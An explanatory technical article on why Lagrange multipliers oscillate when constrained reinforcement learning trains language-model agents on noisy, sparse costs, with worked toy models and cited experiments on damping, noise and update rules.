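# Lagrange multiplier instability with noisy costs from long language-model episodes

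## Constrained training and the multiplier

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to do well at a task while keeping an unwanted quantity, such as harm, money spent or computation, under a stated limit. The most common method penalises the unwanted quantity. A single number, the Lagrange multiplier, sets the strength of the penalty, rising while the system exceeds the limit and falling while it stays below. The method comes from classical optimisation, and researchers tried it on simulated robots before language models. They now also use it on agents, which are language models that work through a task over many turns using tools. The multiplier and the system's behaviour form a feedback loop that can oscillate, and with agents the loop has to run on few, noisy measurements.

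Suppose an agent does office chores such as reading mail, searching files, making payments and writing to colleagues. Its developer wants it to finish as many tasks as possible while at most 5% of its attempts contain a harmful action, such as deleting a file that nobody asked it to touch or mailing private data to a stranger. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained tool-using agents under a constraint much like this one, which allowed them to overspend a budget of steps, tool calls or tokens in 5% of attempts.

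### The constrained problem

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. Here the policy is a language model, which uses the task and the history so far to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, including all model turns and tool calls. At the end of each episode, the training software records a reward, which is 1 if the agent finished the task and 0 otherwise, and a cost, which is 1 if the episode contained a harmful action and 0 otherwise.

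J_R is the average reward over tasks and episodes, J_C is the average cost, and d is the cost limit, the highest average cost the developer allows. The cost is yes-or-no, so J_C is the share of episodes that contain harm, and the limit here is d = 0.05. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) chose yes-or-no costs in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* so that a designer can state the limit as a rate of behaviour.

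The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, take it from Eitan Altman's work of the 1990s. With a single cost, the problem for a policy π is:

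maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than it may sound. An agent that never does harm on easy tasks but does harm in 20% of hard ones meets a 5% limit if a quarter of its tasks are hard. Lamb and colleagues point out that when a cost measures an amount, a limit on its average can also hide frequent violations. If the limit is 20 tool calls on average, half the episodes can use 30 as long as the other half use 10. A yes-or-no cost avoids this problem, but it treats deleting one file the same as deleting forty.

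### The price and its two updates

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The bracketed term is the excess, g, which is the average cost minus the limit. It is positive when the agent breaks the limit. The multiplier λ is never negative, and it converts cost into units of reward. Since λd does not depend on what the agent does, the policy effectively trains on reward minus λ times cost. At λ = 0.8, a harmless success scores 1, a harmful success 0.2, a harmless failure 0 and a harmful failure −0.8. Once λ passes 1, a harmful success scores lower than a harmless failure.

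Training alternates two updates. In the policy step, the trainer holds λ fixed and adjusts the model's weights so that L goes up. The trainer then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d))

In this rule, called dual ascent, Ĵ_C is the average cost in the batch of episodes just collected, an estimate of the true J_C. The dual step size η sets how much the multiplier changes per unit of excess cost.

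Suppose λ = 0.8, η = 1, and the office agent has completed 64 episodes, 6 of them harmful. Then Ĵ_C = 6/64 = 0.094, the excess is 0.044, and λ rises to 0.844. If 2 of 64 episodes are harmful after the next policy step, the excess is −0.019 and λ falls to 0.825. If the agent keeps doing less harm than the limit allows, λ keeps falling until the "max" stops it at zero, where the agent trains on task reward alone.

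Published step sizes vary widely. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), which limits the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals in a model that reads images and text, used η = 0.5. Lamb and colleagues used the equivalent of 0.06 for their larger model and 0.24 for their smaller one. The same excess of 0.044 would move the multiplier by 0.022 with a step size of 0.5 and by less than 0.003 with a step size of 0.06.

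### Why learn the price

Many developers skip the second update and use a constant multiplier. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly describes its penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier held constant throughout training. The developer knows the limit but must choose the constant without knowing which value will produce that limit.

A toy version of the office agent, for example, can work either carefully or fast. Working carefully, it finishes 60% of tasks and never does harm. Working fast, it finishes 70% and does harm in 12.5% of episodes. With a multiplier of 0.75, fast work scores 0.70 − 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.606, more than the 0.60 for careful work, so the agent always works fast and far exceeds the 5% limit on harm. With a multiplier of 0.85, fast work scores only 0.594, so the agent always works carefully and gives up success that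 the limit would have permitted. The best policy within the limit works fast 40% of the time, which gives 64% success and exactly 5% harm.

The correct multiplier, λ*, is the value at which the best policy within the limit also maximises the Lagrangian. In the toy case it is 0.8, where the two ways of working tie. λ* is also the rate at which task success rises as the limit is loosened, so raising the limit from 5% to 6% would increase task success by about 0.8 of a percentage point. If λ* is above zero, the best policy is exactly at the limit, and if it is zero, the agent would stay within the limit without any penalty.

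In theory, such a price exists under fairly mild conditions. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) assumes a Slater-type condition, roughly that some policy stays strictly within the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof that the constrained problem and its priced version then have the same best value. It adds that the alternating method finds the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, which is far from the conditions of a real training run. Even training at λ* may not hold the agent at the limit. In the toy case, an agent that trains at a constant 0.8 has no reason to prefer the 40% mix to working fast all the time. Real policies usually shift more gradually, but the price that holds them at the limit also drifts as they learn. Stooke and colleagues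 note that the pressure on costs can change as the agent gets better at earning reward, so the price has to respond.

Some experiments favour a learned multiplier. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model to keep its average answer length within a set number of tokens (word fragments). With a learned multiplier, the model averaged 50.3% on four benchmarks, using 2,462 tokens per answer. A rival method with a fixed penalty coefficient reached 47.2% with 3,277 tokens, and the model before this training reached 51.1% with 5,176. In one of Han's comparisons, the harm rate on unseen test prompts was 13.3% with no limit, 9.7% with a fixed multiplier of 2, and 7.1% with a learned multiplier that ended close to 2.1. That comparison used a single training seed, so the gap between the last two figures may be partly due to chance.

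A learned multiplier does not automatically produce the most capable agent; the best argument for using one is that it aims at a stated rate. Lamb and colleagues scored each reward design by how far its rate of success within budget fell short of the best design's. The learned multiplier alone, capped at 1, fell short by 7.5 percentage points on average. Giving zero reward to every episode that exceeded the budget fell short by 3.3. The learned multiplier did better than that only when combined with a penalty for the size of the excess, which reduced the shortfall to 2.9.

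### Where the cost comes from

The rule for λ takes Ĵ_C at face value, so it matters how the trainer arrives at the cost of each episode.

Software can count some costs exactly, usually tokens and tool calls, but an exactly counted cost can still be badly designed. Liu and colleagues, who call λ the "effective price of tokens", first penalized every token. This kept rewarding shorter answers even within the limit, and the model collapsed to extremely short ones. They fixed this by penalizing the policy only for tokens over the limit, while still updating the multiplier from the plain average token count.

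Other costs come from a program that checks for a specified event. In a small grid world, Girgis and colleagues assigned costs to their agent for stepping on lava and for letting its battery run below 10%, with a limit of 1% on each. For the office agent, a program could compare the file system before and after an episode and flag any deletion outside a permitted folder. Such a check gives the same result every time it runs on the same episode, but it misses every kind of harm that its programmer did not anticipate.

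The remaining costs come from a cost model, a trained network or a prompted language model that scores how harmful something is. Much of the office agent's harm has to be scored this way, since whether an email gives away a secret depends on what it says and who receives it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains its tool-using agents on the verdicts of a language-model judge "rather than a rule-based verifier", because safety in agents usually lacks a correct label for each step. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained their cost model on human judgements of which answers were harmful. A cost model makes mistakes, and these directly affect the multiplier. When Han repeated the run that had reached 7.1% harm, using the scorer's raw outputs instead of corrected ones, harm came out at 12.7%, barely better than with no limit.

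### PPO and GRPO

The trainer can carry out the policy step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO uses the advantage A of each action, which is how much better things turned out than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a second network, called the value function or critic. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), so the policy gains nothing from pushing ρ further once it has left a narrow band around 1. Dai and colleagues set ε to 0.1. Constrained training usually uses one critic for reward and another for cost, as in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), and the policy follows the reward advantage minus λ times the cost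 advantage. Dai and colleagues also divided the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ would not inflate the whole step.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not use a critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO uses the group's average score as the expected score. Suppose the office agent tries one task four times at λ = 0.8 and produces each of the four outcomes above once, with scores of 1, 0.2, 0 and −0.8. The mean is 0.1, so the advantages are 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.9. The harmful success still has a small positive advantage, so the policy step will make it slightly more likely. At λ = 1 its advantage in this group would be zero. Standard GRPO then divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that Lamb and colleagues left out. Every token the agent wrote in an episode receives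 that episode's advantage, whether or not the token contributed to the harm.

### Why episodes are few

An update is one round of collecting episodes and then changing the policy and the multiplier. For agents, collecting the episodes is nearly all of the difficulty. A software-engineering agent inspects files, runs commands and reads the results, and according to *WAR* (2026) one episode often reaches tens of thousands of tokens. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) profiled two training runs on 16 high-end processors and found that collecting episodes took more than 70% of the total time. The models have to process the growing history at every turn, which accounted for 77% of all tokens in one run and 86% in the other.

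Waiting for slow episodes also adds to the collection time. In the same runs, three quarters of the episodes finished within 30% of that time, and the rest of it was spent on stragglers. GRPO is especially affected because it cannot compute a group's average until the last episode in the group finishes. *Pacemaker* (2026) shows a group of eight in which one slow episode held up the seven finished ones by a factor of 3.2. Some episodes are very slow. The search agent in *VSearcher* (2026) could make up to 30 tool calls per episode, with a time limit of two and a half hours.

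So training runs are usually short. Lamb and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model for 120 updates, each with 8 episodes on each of 8 tasks, or 64 episodes in total. They trained their 4-billion-parameter model for 80 updates of 256 episodes each. Well-equipped teams can collect more. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports a software-engineering run that trained on about 1,024 episodes per update. But for many developers, it is realistic to expect about a hundred updates with tens of episodes in each. If the office agent's rate of harmful episodes is exactly at its 5% limit, 64 episodes will contain about three harmful ones, and the multiplier is adjusted based on that count.

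## Why the multiplier oscillates even when costs are exact

Suppose the trainer could escape the small counts and measure the true average cost of each policy exactly. The multiplier would still tend to overshoot, because of how dual ascent arrives at its value. Apart from the floor at zero, the rule is a running sum:

λ = starting value + η × (sum of all past excesses)

The multiplier λ sums past violations, so it keeps growing while the cost exceeds the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost gets back to the limit, λ is usually higher than the value that would hold it there, so the cost falls past the limit. λ then starts to shrink, but it reaches the right value only after the agent has spent some time below the limit. Because the cost is still below the limit at that point, λ keeps shrinking and becomes too low.

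### A model with two variables

A small model makes the timing concrete. Suppose the office agent can buy outside services, such as translations or database searches, and may spend $1 per episode on average. The excess g is its average spending minus $1. Buying help gets more tasks done, so without a price on spending, training would raise the average by 5 cents per update. Each unit of λ pushes it down by 10 cents per update. With a prime for the value after an update:

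g′ = g + a − bλ

λ′ = λ + ηg′

Here a = 0.05, b = 0.1 and η = 0.1. The two pressures cancel at λ* = a/b = 0.5. Training starts with λ = 0 and the cost exactly at the limit.

After one update the agent spends 5 cents too much, but λ is only 0.005, too small to have much effect. Spending keeps rising until λ passes 0.5, at about update 16, when the excess is close to 50 cents. Spending then falls, but it is still over the limit, so λ keeps rising. Spending returns to $1 at about update 31. By then λ is close to 1, twice its correct value, and it pushes spending down to 50 cents by update 47. At about update 63 spending is back at $1, λ is back at zero, and the cycle starts again.

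The cycles stay the same size throughout training. A run of 120 updates, the length that Lamb and colleagues used for their larger model, contains about two cycles, and the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops. The agent spends about 50 cents per episode if training stops after 110 updates and about $1.50 if it stops after 140.

For small steps, a cycle lasts about 2π/√(ηb) updates, and the excess peaks at about λ*√(b/η). Quadrupling η therefore halves both the cycle length and the peak excess, but λ still swings between 0 and twice its correct value. Stooke and colleagues saw the same trend on simulated robots, where larger dual steps made the cost cycles shorter and smaller but eventually lowered the reward.

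This cycle is symmetrical because spending can fall well below $1. A harm rate cannot go below zero, so with a 5% limit the excess is never lower than −0.05, and with η = 0.1 the multiplier can fall by at most 0.005 per update. With the same a and b, the first half of the cycle is unchanged, with harm climbing to about 55% of episodes and λ reaching 1 after 31 updates. But λ then needs another hundred updates to get back to 0.5. In a run of 120 updates, the agent does no harm from update 33 onwards and is still overcautious at the end. The cost curve shows one large spike followed by no harm, so someone looking at it might not recognise an oscillation.

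### Where damping comes from

John Platt and Alan Barr analysed this feedback in 1988, for a neural system that changes continuously instead of in steps. In the version that Stooke and colleagues give, a system with weights x minimises a loss f(x) subject to g(x) = 0:

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

A dot means a rate of change over time, and ∇ means the slope with respect to the weights. For the office agent, f would be minus the average reward, g the excess, and α the counterpart of the dual step size. The limit is an equality here to keep the algebra short, and standard techniques extend the result to "at most d". Taking the rate of change of the first equation brings in λ̇, and the second equation then supplies its value. The result is:

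ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term acts as the spring's force, which grows as the cost moves further from its limit. The middle term acts as friction, and the matrix A sets its strength.

The matrices ∇²f and ∇²g hold second derivatives, which measure how the slopes of the loss and the cost change as the weights move. If the weighted sum of the loss and the cost has upward curvature in every direction, A is positive definite and friction slows every movement. Platt and Barr proved that the system then converges to a solution that meets the constraint, but noted that it tends to oscillate on the way, with a frequency and settling time that depend on α.

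The two-variable model has no friction because its reward and cost are both linear, which makes A zero. A real policy network's loss can curve upward along some combinations of weights and downward along others, and downward curvature acts as negative friction, which makes the swings grow. The friction also changes as λ rises and falls, because λ multiplies the curvature of the cost.

The equation also explains the delay between the two curves. λ adds up the excess, so it rises fastest when the excess peaks and stops rising when the excess falls to zero. In a regular cycle, λ therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. In the two-variable model, the excess peaks at update 16 and λ at update 31. Stooke and colleagues found this quarter-cycle lag in a simulated four-legged robot whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. Control engineers recognize the lag as the mark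 of a badly tuned integral controller, which acts only on the accumulated error. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports oscillations even with more elaborate controllers, and also attributes them to phase lag, along with sensitivity to settings.

Friction is easy to add to the model. Spending usually has diminishing returns, since the first dollar buys the most useful help, so the push towards more spending should weaken as spending rises. Let a fraction c of the excess disappear at every update:

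g′ = (1 − c)g + a − bλ

The correct value of λ is still 0.5. With c = 0.05, each cycle is about a fifth as large as the one before. With c = 0.19 or more, there are no cycles, and λ rises to 0.5 without passing it.

Language-model training often includes a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which can supply some of this friction. It penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and pulls the policy back harder the further it has moved. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the penalty makes the objective strongly concave, which is the bowl shape turned upside down because the problem is now to maximise. This holds if training can choose the probability of each answer freely, but not in terms of the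 network's weights, which are what training actually changes. The Lagrangian also stays linear in λ, so the penalty adds curvature only on the policy's side, while the usual proofs of fast convergence require it on both.

Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a problem that has no curvature in either player's variables. Both players take gradient steps simultaneously, each using the other's previous position. Every step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is the step size and σ measures how strongly the players affect each other. This factor is always greater than 1, so they spiral outward.

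In the two-variable model, the cycle keeps its size because the multiplier uses the new excess g′. If it used the old excess g instead, each cycle would be about 37% larger than the last. An undamped loop can therefore circle or diverge depending on the order of two lines of code, and collecting costs under older policies worsens the instability. The example is weaker evidence about training with a KL penalty, which it leaves out. In the two-variable model with simultaneous updates, any friction c greater than ηb, here 0.01, makes the spiral turn inward.

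### Slowing the multiplier down

The classical remedy for oscillation is to let the policy adapt much faster than the multiplier λ, which theorists call separation of timescales. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trace this approach to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar, who showed that λ converges to its optimal value if the policy and the value function learn on a faster timescale than λ.

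Separation helps because it turns two coupled problems into one. Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at multiplier λ. If the policy reaches its best response before λ changes, the measured excess is the negative of D's slope. D is convex, so every local minimum is global, and its lowest point is at λ*. Updating λ is then ordinary gradient descent on a function of one variable. With small enough steps, λ no longer responds to a policy that is still changing.

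Updating λ slowly enough for the agent to keep up doesn't prevent oscillation if the agent's best response jumps at some value of λ, as it does for the careful-or-fast agent from the previous section. λ would hover around 0.8 while the agent flipped between always working fast and always working carefully, without settling on the required 40% of fast work.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. Each price then has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with the price. With a bonus weight of 0.05, the toy agent works fast exactly 40% of the time at λ = 0.96. The bonus raises the correct price from 0.8, but this does no harm because dual ascent finds the new price in the same way.

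Training the policy to its best response before every multiplier update would require a complete training run each time, which is impractical with a language model. Lu and colleagues therefore also analyse methods that take only K policy steps between updates. Their bound on the total number of policy steps needed to reduce the final policy's error to ε grows, ignoring logarithmic factors, as (1/ε)^(2 + 3/2^K). The exponent is 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two, and close to 2 for many, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 11 with one step and about 4 with many. These worst-case bounds assume a good initial policy and apply to policies that are tables of probabilities, with an extension to log-linear ones, so they can't be used to predict how long an agent's training will take.

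Their method also shrinks λ slightly at each update, which damps the oscillation. In the original model without diminishing returns, shrinking λ by 1% per update makes each cycle about a quarter smaller than the last. But λ then keeps shrinking even when the cost is exactly at the limit, so the cost has to stay 5 cents above the limit to hold λ steady. A developer who uses this shrinkage would have to set the limit a little lower than the one they want.

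A slow multiplier leads to more total violation, because λ can rise only when costs exceed the limit. For λ to get from zero to λ*, the excesses of all updates have to add up to λ*/η, whatever path the policy takes. In the spending example, this total is $5 with η = 0.1 (for instance, 50 updates at 10 cents over the limit) and $50 with η = 0.01. Stooke and colleagues raise the same objection to the convergence proofs, whose slow multipliers may allow many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

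The table shows what this means for 120-update runs of the spending model. With c = 0.05, the cycles disappear only if η falls from 0.1 to about 0.0064.

| Friction c | Dual step η | Highest excess | Highest λ | Excess at update 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | $0.50 at update 16 | 1.00 | −$0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | $0.36 at update 13 | 0.72 | −$0.02 |
| 0.19 | 0.1 | $0.19 at update 10 | 0.50 | $0.00 |
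| 0.05 | 0.0064 | $0.74 at update 39 | 0.41 | $0.28 |

With the slow multiplier in the last row, λ changes smoothly and doesn't overshoot, but the agent exceeds its limit in all 120 updates. The faster multiplier in the second row overshoots but is nearly on target by the end. The slow setting would be reasonable for a run with thousands of updates that each take little compute, but it hardly enforces the limit in a run with only a hundred compute-heavy ones.

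Starting λ near its correct value would avoid most of the initial violation, but the developer rarely knows that value. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the constrained-training toolkit OmniSafe, describes a difficult compromise in which a large starting value or step size can lead to low reward and a small one can lead to violations.

### The average policy and the last one

Most convergence theorems for this kind of training are about an average, so they are consistent with the oscillation that practitioners keep seeing. Over one full cycle of the undamped spending model, the excess averages zero and λ averages 0.5, as they should, but hardly any single policy in the cycle is at the spending limit.

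The average is a mixture policy, meaning that the developer stores the policy from every update and picks one at random before each episode. Lu and colleagues point out that this requires keeping every intermediate policy, and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random draw, so any one of the stored policies may break the limit badly. In the undamped model, about half of them overspend, the worst by 50 cents an episode.

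Storage alone makes the mixture awkward for large models. A model with 9 billion parameters takes about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 120 copies need more than 2 terabytes. The operator must also keep many of these copies loaded or swap them between episodes. Training only a small set of added weights would make the copies much smaller, but the agent's behaviour would still depend on which copy was drawn. The guarantee also does not carry over to a single model with averaged weights, because such a model does not generally behave like the average of the networks.

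Developers normally deploy the last policy, or "last iterate". Writing about language models, Li and colleagues note that standard methods guarantee only that the average converges, while the deployed model is the one that training ends with. Lu and colleagues show the difference between the average and the last iterate in a problem with two possible actions, about as simple as the careful-or-fast agent's. A standard method that updates policy and multiplier in turn kept oscillating, while their regularised method, which takes a single policy step per multiplier update, settled at the best policy within the limit.

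A developer could also save policies during training and deploy the best one. Spoor and colleagues ask whether this should be the aim, since Lagrangian methods approach the limit over time and do not strictly enforce it during training. With exact costs, this approach works well because an oscillating run crosses the limit twice per cycle and the developer can pick a policy near a crossing. However, the developer has to be able to identify those policies, and choosing one afterwards does not prevent harm during training.

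### Oscillation in experiments

Direct reports of an oscillating multiplier in language-model training are still rare. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for automated red teaming, provides one. The experiments trained one language model to write prompts that provoke toxic answers from another. Without a constraint, such a model can drift into nonsense, so the experiments limited the average gibberish score of its prompts to 0.1 and used a multiplier to enforce this. With plain dual ascent, success depended heavily on the multiplier's learning rate, and an unsuitable rate caused "severe oscillation" and unstable training.

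The gibberish score came from a trained detector, so the costs were not exact. But the conditions were much easier than in agent training, and few agent developers can expect a steadier measurement. The prompts were at most ten tokens long, and the standard setting used 256 of them per update, for a total of 50,000 queries, or about 195 updates.

Zheng and colleagues replaced dual ascent with a rule that looks only at which side of the limit the cost is on. If y is 1 when the cost exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, the new rule takes gradient steps to reduce

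−y ln λ − (1 − y) ln(1 − λ)

The new rule updates λ using the cross-entropy loss used in yes-or-no classifiers. A violation moves λ towards 1, and compliance moves it towards 0. A large violation has no more effect than a small one, so a single bad stretch can't send λ very high. In the paper's comparison, λ moved more steadily under the new rule, and the model produced fewer gibberish prompts while toxicity stayed high.

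The new rule's logarithms require λ to stay between 0 and 1, so the rule cannot enforce a limit that needs a λ above 1 unless the developer rescales reward or cost. Its steps do not shrink as the cost approaches the limit, so λ keeps moving back and forth around the right value. The rule also still accumulates past violations, so some of the lag remains. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with three random seeds per setting, so they do not show how the rule behaves with a modern agent.

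*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compares a new method for self-driving vehicles with two Lagrangian methods whose multipliers start at 5. The multiplier grew rapidly after safety violations, and because it scales the cost term of the policy gradient, the gradients became enormous. The critic's errors then fluctuated widely, and both driving cost and the share of unsafe outcomes oscillated in all the training scenarios. In terms of the two-variable model, the oscillation came from the policy moving too far per update when λ was high. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as Dai and colleagues did, addresses this problem but not the lag. The comparison used a single random seed and was meant to promote the new method.

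The most systematic evidence on the multiplier itself comes from simulated robots. Spoor and colleagues began with four navigation tasks in which a simple robot moves around a plane, pursuing a goal while avoiding certain areas or objects, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. To find the right multiplier, they trained separate policies at 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds each, and noted where the cost curve crossed 25. They then compared the policies at that fixed value with policies trained by dual ascent, in which the multiplier started at 1 and was updated with a step size of 0.035.

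The right multiplier differed from task to task, and results varied a great deal between seeds. Under dual ascent, the multiplier oscillated during training. Adding a term that reacts to the current excess cost could reduce the oscillation, but only with careful tuning, and it did not consistently improve the results. Despite the oscillation, dual ascent matched the reward and cost of the best fixed multiplier on two of the tasks and did better on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the very different path that learning takes when the multiplier changes. A fixed multiplier could also miss the cost limit by a wide margin, as on one task where the value chosen for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of only 4.75.

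A revised version of the study covers eight tasks, with two cost limits for each, and 2,480 training runs. On the four added tasks, in which robots must move fast without breaking a speed constraint, runs with learned multipliers ended with average costs between about 17 and 30 for a limit of 25. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 28, so many runs finished well away from the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

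These end results probably make the oscillating runs look better than they were, because they are averages over the last 5% of training, or about 87 updates (35 million steps at 20,000 steps per update). A run whose cost swings evenly between 10 and 40 during those updates would count as meeting a limit of 25, although the final policy could be at either extreme. The multiplier also had 1,750 updates in which to settle, far more than the hundred or so in a typical agent run.

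## Sampling noise and delay when episodes are long and few

Training a language-model agent adds two kinds of error to the feedback loop, even if the trainer scores every episode correctly. The share of harmful episodes in a batch of a few dozen differs from the policy's average rate, and the batch may come from an earlier version of the policy.

### How far a batch strays from the true rate

If each of n independent episodes is harmful with probability p, the harmful share varies from batch to batch with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 10% and 64 episodes per batch, the standard error is 3.75 percentage points, so about a third of batches have a harmful share below 6% or above 14%. For an office agent exactly at its 5% limit, the same batch size gives a standard error of 2.7 points, more than half the limit.

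GRPO batches are noisier than this, because they contain several episodes of the same task, which tend to turn out alike. Suppose 18% of the office agent's tasks are risky, such as tidying a shared folder, and the agent does harm in 55% of its attempts at these tasks and never on the rest. Its overall rate is still 10%. But in a batch of eight tasks with eight episodes each, the measured rate depends mostly on how many of the tasks are risky. A fifth of batches contain no risky tasks, and about one in six contain three or more.

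The intra-task correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. In this example it is 0.5. For n tasks with T episodes each, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at one task. Here both are 0.045, so the variance is 0.045/8 + 0.045/64 and the standard error is 0.08. The 64 episodes are worth about 14 independent ones.

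A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for task success. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two search agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tool-use problems, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. At those two values, eight groups of eight episodes are equivalent to 20 and 10 independent episodes, respectively. The correlation for harm could be higher or lower than for success, so a developer would have to measure it.

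By the same formula, doubling the attempts per task, from 8 × 8 to 8 × 16, reduces the error only from 0.080 to 0.077, while doubling the tasks reduces it to 0.056. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. GRPO limits how far the runs can be spread, because it needs several attempts at each task to compute its advantages.

A low limit is also hard to check from one batch. At a true rate of 1%, 53% of batches of 64 independent episodes contain no violations. The figure rises to 85% if a few risky tasks cause all the harm, with the same correlation of 0.5. A single harmful episode puts a batch's measured rate at 1.6%, so with a 1% limit the measured rate is always either zero or above the limit. A sample needs about 300 independent episodes, nearly five batches, to have a 95% chance of containing at least one violation.

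Using several multipliers leaves less data for updating each one. Lamb and colleagues used a separate multiplier for each training budget so that an agent could not offset violations of tight budgets by complying with generous ones. If eight tasks were split evenly among four budgets, each multiplier update would use two tasks. At a 10% overspend rate and the same correlation, the standard error of each measured overspend rate would be 0.16.

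### What the noise does to the multiplier

Dual ascent adds η times each reading's error to λ. Errors from different batches partly cancel, but what remains still grows. If the policy does not respond to λ, the multiplier drifts after k updates by about

ησ√k

where σ is the standard error of one reading. With σ = 0.08 and η = 0.1, the drift over 100 updates is 0.08. With η = 0.5, the step size that Han used, it is 0.4, half of the correct price in the careful-or-fast example.

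A real policy does respond, which limits the drift but turns it into an oscillation. In the spending model of the previous section, suppose the batch average is typically off by 8 cents. Without friction, the noise starts a cycle and keeps adding to it, even if the agent starts with the right λ and exactly at its limit. After 120 updates, true spending is typically 6 cents off the limit. With friction at c = 0.05, each cycle would be a fifth the size of the last if there were no noise. With noise, the cycle doesn't die out, and true spending keeps moving around the limit by about 2.5 cents and λ by 0.03. Raising η to 0.5 increases these figures to 5.7 cents and 0.13.

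A faster multiplier helped when costs were exact, but it also passes more noise to the policy. A developer who sees λ oscillate in a single short run can't easily tell whether the loop is badly tuned or the batches are too small.

The floor at zero biases λ upward. Consider an agent whose true harm rate equals the limit even without a penalty, so that λ* is zero. Batches with less harm than the true rate cannot push λ below zero, but batches with more harm push it up. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.08, and again ignoring the policy's response, λ averages about 0.06 after 100 updates, although the errors average zero. The agent then gives up some task success to avoid harm that was already within the limit.

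### Adam on the multiplier

Many implementations update the multiplier with Adam, the optimiser that usually trains the network's weights, instead of adding η times the excess directly. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first update, this amounts to dividing the excess by its own size, so λ moves up or down by the full learning rate.

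*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* documents this in simulated driving. The first measured excess was 45.45 in one run and 150.40 in another, but in both λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036, a step equal to the learning rate of 0.035. Later steps depended on the running averages, but at this learning rate no run in the main set moved λ by more than 0.046 in one update. The study also added an image-based danger score to the excess. Replaying 8,572 logged updates from 189 runs without this score changed λ by at most 0.00036, because the added term never exceeded 0.005 while the median excess was about 15.

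Updating λ with Adam allows the same learning rate to work whether the cost counts tokens or harmful episodes, and prevents one terrible batch from sending λ very high. But Adam rescales noise just as it rescales signal. If the cost stays around its limit from the start, the readings are mostly noise, and larger batches no longer steady λ. At a learning rate of 0.035, it drifts by about 0.3 over 100 updates whether each batch holds 64 episodes or 6,400. A large early excess makes later steps smaller because it stays in Adam's running average of squared gradients for the rest of a short run. The smaller steps reduce the noise in λ but also make it slow to correct later violations.

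Adam also adds delay, since at its usual settings the running average of the gradient reaches back about ten updates. The driving study probably had a second source of delay, because its multiplier seems to have responded to the mean cost of the last 100 completed episodes. The study's equations average only the current update's episodes, but its logged costs are 100-episode means, and recomputing λ from them reproduced the recorded values to within a millionth. In the racing task, which collected 20 episodes per update, the 100-episode mean covers five updates.

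### Slow episodes

Stragglers are hard to predict. *Heddle* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) profiled coding agents whose slowest episode took more than four times as long as the median one. Two attempts at the same task can begin with similar code and diverge when one fails a test and has to repair its code. Episodes can also lengthen during training. On the agent benchmark in *Libra* (2026), the average sequence grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens as the policy changed, so a delay measured at the start of a run may greatly underestimate the delay at the end.

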